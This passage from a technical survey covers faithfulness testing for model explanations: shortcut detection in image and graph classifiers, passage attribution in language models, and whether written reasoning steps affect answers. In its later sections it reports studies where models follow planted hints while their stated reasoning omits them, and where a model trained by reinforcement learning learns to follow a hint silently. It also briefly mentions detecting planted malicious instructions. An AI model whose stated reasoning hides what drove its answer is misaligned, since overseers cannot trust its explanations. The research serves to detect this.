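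However, some of the retrained network's 95.0% accuracy may come from the positions of the selected pixels, through the mask leak that Rong and colleagues found. The accuracy therefore may not show that the pixels' values are informative.

The original network's 94.8% has a second possible explanation. The search tries a huge number of masked images and keeps those that the network classifies confidently, so it may cause the kind of rerouting that Zhang and McMillan found. Consistent with this, another ResNet18, trained on the same data with a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the selected subsets correctly. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different networks rely on different patterns, but the subsets may also work because of quirks in how one network responds to blanked-out images. The experiment establishes that the pixels are sufficient with zeros everywhere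 else, but not that the network relied on them in the full photograph.

The size of the sufficient subsets did relate to the network's ordinary behaviour. Misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them and lower confidence would normally require more pixels. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased both accuracy and the size of the subsets.

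### Faithfulness and generalisation in graphs

A shortcut does the most harm on new data where the pattern no longer correlates with the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove a link between the sufficiency of explanations and stability on such data for GNNs that select a subgraph and predict from it. They assume that each graph has an invariant part, such as a motif, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, while the rest of the graph may change.

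Even when a selector finds exactly the invariant part of a graph, the prediction still depends on the domain if the explanation is not strictly sufficient. In that case, some change to the rest of the graph alters the output (Proposition 5). The GNNs that highlighted a digit while relying on the colour of the corners had this flaw.

Theorem 1 puts a limit on the damage. Let $p(y \mid G)$ be the probability that the model gives to the true label. The difference between its average in the familiar domain (id) and the new one (ood) satisfies

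$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{id}}[p(y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}[p(y \mid G)]\Big| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[k_1(\lambda_{\text{topo}}^{\text{id}} + \lambda_{\text{topo}}^{\text{ood}}) + k_2(\lambda_{\text{feat}}^{\text{id}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}}^{\text{ood}}) + \lambda_{\text{suff}}^{\text{id}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}^{\text{ood}}\Big].$$

The terms $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$ measure how far the explanation's edges and node features are from the invariant part. $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ measures how much the output changes when the rest of the graph changes, so a lower value is better. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how sharply the model's output can change with its input. The expectation on the right is over the possible invariant parts.

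The proof relies on the invariant part of the graph. If the explanation is close to this part and the rest of the graph has little effect, the output must be similar in both domains. The theorem guarantees stability, not accuracy, because a model that does equally badly in both domains has no gap. A poor explanation doesn't imply a large gap either, because the right side of the inequality is only an upper limit.

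In experiments, the gap correlated at −0.83 with a combined measure of faithfulness and closeness to the invariant part. With accuracy in place of probability, the correlation was −0.74. Both results are statistically significant, but they come from only three GNN designs on three artificial datasets. They also do not separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of finding the right subgraph.

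*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes to turn this around and score explanations by how well they help a new model generalise. It finds the connected subgraph that an explanation method highlights most often and marks every copy of it in the training graphs. It then trains a new GNN with a penalty for sensitivity to unmarked nodes, and tests it on graphs of a different kind, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain in accuracy:

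$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If accuracy on the new graphs rises from 70% to 77%, for example, the score is 10%.

The study trained 11,200 models with eight explanation methods and four GNN designs. One design gained between 0.01% and 10.6% in the main comparison when the known motifs or chemists' annotations served as explanations. Most explanation methods also brought gains on MUTAG, though smaller ones. These figures are probably too favourable, because the study tested each model on several new kinds of graph and reported only the largest gain. On artificial graphs with triangles, many methods scored exactly zero because their most common subgraph was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so no node was left to penalise.

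This score measures whether an explanation identifies something useful for the task, not whether the original GNN used it. A new model trained to focus on a shortcut would probably generalise badly, so a low score can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly identifies a shortcut. Removal tests on the original GNN can help distinguish the two cases.

### The completed inference

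The argument from a heatmap to a verdict assumed that the attribution was faithful. Planted-cue experiments show how unsafe that assumption is. Tests can replace it:

1. The attribution names $S$ as the part of the input on which the prediction rests.
2. Replacing $S$ changes the prediction, and replacing everything else does not. Control edits of the same size rule out damage from the filler.
3. The same dependence recurs across many inputs.
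4. Putting the pattern into other inputs moves their predictions towards the same class, and putting in an unrelated pattern does not.
5. $S$ holds only a superficial pattern, and not the content that should decide the case.
6. Therefore the model's behaviour on inputs of this kind is pattern-based.

Premise 2 rules out patterns that are merely conspicuous, such as the tag in the heatmaps of models that ignored it. Premise 3 is needed because a search can find something peculiar in almost any single image, and a model may use different strategies for different images.

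Researchers have several ways to test for recurrence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attributed importance, and uses statistical tests to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset. The method avoids judging heatmaps one by one but still relies on the attributions.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers directly from their predictions. Among texts whose correct label contradicts a suspected cue, it checks whether the model predicts the cue's label more often when the cue is present than when it is absent. Suppose a film classifier labels 30% of negative reviews as positive if they mention a famous director, and 10% if they do not. The name probably influences the model, but reviews that mention the director may also differ in other ways. *UNMASK* therefore uses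 this comparison only to choose which cues to test with edited texts.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of hiding a named concept in many images. A vision-language model finds 50 images that show the concept and locates it in each. The method masks those regions and divides the average drop in the tested model's score by its standard deviation, so inconsistent effects count for less. *Hide and Seek* found that, in image-captioning models, a tie or a toaster made captions more likely to describe men, and a cake or a hair dryer made them more likely to describe women. In comparisons using known annotations, the method agreed with the reference values better than TCAV did, but those values also came from masking concepts, which favours this method.

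The test of premise 4 repeats the sufficiency test with real images in place of a filler. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score does this for a tag, which is easy to paste into an image. Other patterns are harder to transfer. For chest X-rays, *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to edit the image, partly because experts would otherwise have to review large sets of heatmaps. An edit may change more than the intended feature, so it needs controls too.

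The tests also help show how a pattern combines with the proper content. The table lists the expected results for four classifiers, each of which answers "horse" under different conditions.

| Answers "horse" if it finds | Erase the tag from a tagged horse photograph | Replace everything except the tag | Paste the tag into a photograph without a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag | Prediction changes | Still "horse" | Becomes "horse" |
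| A tag or a horse | Still "horse" | Still "horse" | Becomes "horse" |
| A tag and a horse | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Still not "horse" |
| A horse | Still "horse" | Prediction changes | Still not "horse" |

Only the first classifier meets premise 2 in full, but the second and third also use the tag. The second would call any tagged car a horse, and the third would miss every horse without a tag. A pattern that fails one of the tests may therefore still be a shortcut that matters in practice. To rule out the tag as a shortcut, a tester would have to show that neither erasing nor adding it changes the prediction, including when it is added to photographs of horses that have no tag.

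## Removing words, passages and reasoning steps from language models

Testers can treat a prompt much as they treated the horse photographs. They remove words, retrieved passages or written reasoning steps and see what happens to the answer. The answer is now a text, which the model may word differently on each run, so testers often hold the original response $R$ fixed and track how probable it remains. If $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and $X$ is the prompt, the score is

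$$\log p(R \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(r_t \mid X, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Deleting words leaves no gap to fill, but it can change the meaning of the remaining words. If a prompt mentions John, then Charlie, then what "he" does, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Questions cut to a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to a model's prediction and stops when any further deletion would change it. They applied it to models that answered questions about a paragraph, answered questions about an image, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The texts shrank to an average of 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively, without changing the models' predictions.

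In one case, a paragraph described how Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Given only the word "did" from the question, it returned the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By contrast, people's accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41% when they saw the reduced versions.

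The word "Did" was sufficient for the answer in the baseline sense, but the paragraph was never removed. Ju and colleagues' model often gave the same answer with the question deleted, so the model here may also have relied mostly on the paragraph.

Feng and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be uncertain about fragments. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on reduced texts, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Reduced inputs for the other two tasks grew less. Distribution shift therefore explains part of the effect, but the models still needed surprisingly few words.

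Removing words also changed the importance of those that remained. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. The words left after a reduction may therefore differ from those that a heatmap of the full question would highlight.

### Attributing an answer to passages

Many assistants retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. A cited passage may support a statement without having caused the model to make it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the cause by removing sentences at random:

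1. Split the retrieved text into $d$ sentences. Draw a random list $v$ of zeros and ones, and delete the sentences marked 0.
2. Compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response given the shortened text.
3. Repeat, usually 32 times in all, and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution for sentence $i$. The fit penalises large weights, so most weights become zero. The number of runs needed therefore grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, so 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples.

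Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the response at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients, text similarity or leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time. When they planted malicious instructions in the text, the method ranked the planted instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

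Redundant sentences cause problems, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose $m$ sentences state the same fact, and including one or more of them raises the left side of the equation by 6. If $m$ is at least 2, leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero. Without the penalty, the linear fit gives each sentence $6/2^{m-1}$, which is 3 for two copies and 0.375 for five. The penalty could easily reduce 0.375 to zero, and the answer would then appear to have no source.

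A second weakness is that deletion can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. If a response says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, deleting the source of the birth year barely affects the second statement, because the first is still there. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations with AI agents by recursively tracing each statement back through earlier turns. Adding this step to ContextCite improved every measure on all four models tested, although each ContextCite call took 64 passes over the conversation. *TracLLM* (2025) found ContextCite's results sub-optimal for long contexts and described it as a version of LIME that gives every altered copy of the context equal weight.

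In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the leave-one-out effects of all tokens at once. They represent the removal of token $i$ with a variable $w_i$ from 0 to 1 that weakens the model's attention to that token. The gradient at the full prompt gives every token's first-order effect, and random probes estimate the higher-order terms. If those terms shrink fast enough, about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations keep the error proportional to $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt. They tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The method needs less computation than running leave-one-out directly, but it still misses redundant passages.

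### Facts that the model already knows

A model may also remember a fact that its retrieved passages contain, so deleting the fact from the passages may not change the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore replace the fact instead. For example, they change a date everywhere in the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false date, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original date, it answered from memory.

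Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these claims. Leave-one-out barely distinguished them from claims based on the passages, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.51 on the one model tested, which is no better than guessing. Deleting a passage removes support for a claim without suggesting a different answer, so the model can still draw the claim from another passage or from memory, and the claim's score hardly drops whichever source the model first used.

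Replacing text can also distort the results. For one model, the share of claims counted as coming from memory was 4.6% when the false dates were two to five years off and 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years off. In some of the latter cases, the model probably read the passage and rejected the date as absurd.

A model that can produce a fact from memory may still answer from a passage. One model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but its answers followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

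### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

ContextCite and leave-one-out need the probability of a chosen response, which many companies do not provide for their models. An auditor might study an open model instead and assume that the closed one depends on the same sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

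Their main benchmark, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. The score is $\ell = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, and a sentence's effect is the change in $\ell$ from deleting that sentence. They measured agreement between two models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear function of the other's.

The median agreement between models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. For the effects of deleting single words, agreement fell to 0.168. Open models distributed their attention across sentences in similar ways, with a median agreement of 0.904. But attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in deletion effects in another, so similar attention patterns are almost no evidence that two models depend on the same parts of a text.

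The gap between predictions and effects is less striking than it first appears. Two models that usually answer correctly produce one cluster of scores for "yes" questions and another for "no" questions, which raises $r^2$ even if their confidence within each cluster is unrelated. Separating the questions by their correct answer removes this advantage:

| BoolQ questions | Agreement in predictions | Agreement in deletion effects |
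|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows exaggerate the reversal, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of predictions, which lowers their correlation. Still, the results do not support a general claim that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons.

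A stand-in model worked best when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of prompts where this support was greatest, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. The study covers tasks with a few fixed answers, and it could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because they expose no log-probabilities.

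### Removing single reasoning steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take these steps as an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether the answers depend on these steps. They asked 16 models to think step by step on up to six tasks, covering sentiment, mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and science. They treated each sentence of a response as a step and measured necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of steps that lead to the original answer when shown without the other steps.

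| Model | Sentiment, necessity | Sentiment, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

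Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without written steps, and distinguish three modes of reasoning. Reasoning is "genuine" if the steps raise accuracy and single steps matter, as they report for o4-mini. It is "scaffolding" if the steps raise accuracy but no single step matters. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy in mathematics, for example, was 96% with steps and 2% without. It is "decorative" if the steps don't raise accuracy and no single step matters, as for GPT-5.4 on sentiment. They credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for how much single steps matter in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

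Some of these figures look like measurement errors. Sentiment has only two possible answers, and the prompt still contained the review even when it included only one reasoning step. Guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it in 1.6% of cases. The software probably failed to obtain or read many of o4-mini's answers. If it counted these failures as changed answers, they would inflate the necessity figures as well. Kimi-K2.5's 3% accuracy on sentiment without written steps may be a similar error, although Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem.

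The paper itself shows how much the reading of answers matters. Correcting the software for news topics changed Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

The low necessity figures are easier to believe, but those tests also left the question visible to the model, so GPT-5.4 could judge a short film review again from its text, whichever reasoning steps the tester had deleted.

### Why an unchanged answer does not show that a step was unused

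Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left from four boxes of six after three break. It writes "4 × 6 = 24", then "24 − 3 = 21", and answers 21. If a tester deletes the first step, the second still contains the number 24. If the tester deletes the second step instead, the model can redo the subtraction. Neither deletion changes the answer, even if the model used both steps when it first answered.

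Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a formula. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the OR function.

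*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tried to rule out recomputation by leaving the rest of the reasoning in place and replacing the text of a suspect step with text of the same length from another problem. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing steps elsewhere lowered it by about two points. The paper concludes that the model did not use the suspect steps. But another step could have supplied the same information, and the small drop for steps elsewhere suggests that this was common.

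Evidence from inside a model can reveal an influence that deletion misses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It warns that several circuits may compute the same behaviour, so unchanged performance after deleting the vectors does not prove they had no influence. When the vectors' influence was large, they could steer a model to the right answer despite a corrupted prompt.

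A reasoning step can also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after every step. This probability often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Some of the later steps may have been checks that found no error but might have changed the answer if it had been wrong.

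Replacing a result is more informative than deleting it. If the tester changes 24 to 26 in both steps and cuts the final 21, an answer of 23 shows that the model used the written number. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) made such edits, and 88.2% of 873 answers changed. Changing the model's internal activations instead gave a rate 11.4 points lower, with the largest gap, 20.2 points, on the easiest problems. The paper concludes that editing text overstates dependence. But the comparison used activations at a single layer, which may miss information that travels by other routes.

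Even a successful replacement only shows which source determines the model's output when the text and the model's own calculation conflict. They normally agree, and in those cases the model could be using either.

Late steps can also seem more important than they are. If the last line states the answer, the model may copy it. To test this, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) built 500 mathematics solutions with correct steps and a wrong final line.

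### Blocking attention to the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the text intact and block the model's access to parts of it. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. One mask prevents the answer from attending to the prompt, so prompt information can reach it only through the reasoning. Another prevents it from attending to the reasoning. They compare the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones:

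$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big).$$

A large first value suggests that the answer relies on something in the prompt that the reasoning omits. A large second value suggests that the reasoning is necessary. The entropy $H_q(A \mid C)$ also measures a separate model $q$'s uncertainty about the answer when given only the reasoning. Low entropy means that the reasoning determines the answer, but doesn't show that the first model used it. Jia and colleagues also compute how much of the answer's gradient falls on the prompt and how much on the reasoning.

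To check these measures, the researchers added hints to difficult science questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the masking measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. Masking the reasoning leaves the prompt available, so the model may recompute what was masked, as it may when steps are deleted. A measure could also easily pass this check by luck, since it only had to put two models in order.

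### Pattern matching or reasoning

A model whose written steps are decorative may still have computed the answer internally instead of matching a pattern. Necessary steps also do not prove that a model reasoned. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews whose sentiment depended on one keyword, and MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity of 100% on them, although looking up the keyword would have solved the task.

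On reviews with conflicting cues, such as bad acting and a beautiful story, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. This suggests that written steps may matter more when a model has to weigh evidence, although each task had only 100 examples.

Planted cues give clearer evidence of pattern-based behaviour. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Among the cases where the model switched to that option, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59%, and DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model, did so in 7%. The cue caused most of the switches, though random variation explains a few. Deleting reasoning steps could not have revealed the cue's influence in responses that never mentioned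 it.

Jia and colleagues saw a small model learn such a shortcut when they trained it on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, it followed wrong guesses more and more often, and its written reasoning seldom mentioned them. When the guess is wrong, following it gives a different answer from doing the arithmetic. On most ordinary questions, recalling a familiar pattern and doing the calculation give the same answer, so if a model answers correctly without its written steps, researchers cannot tell from the same tests whether it recalled the pattern or did the calculation internally.
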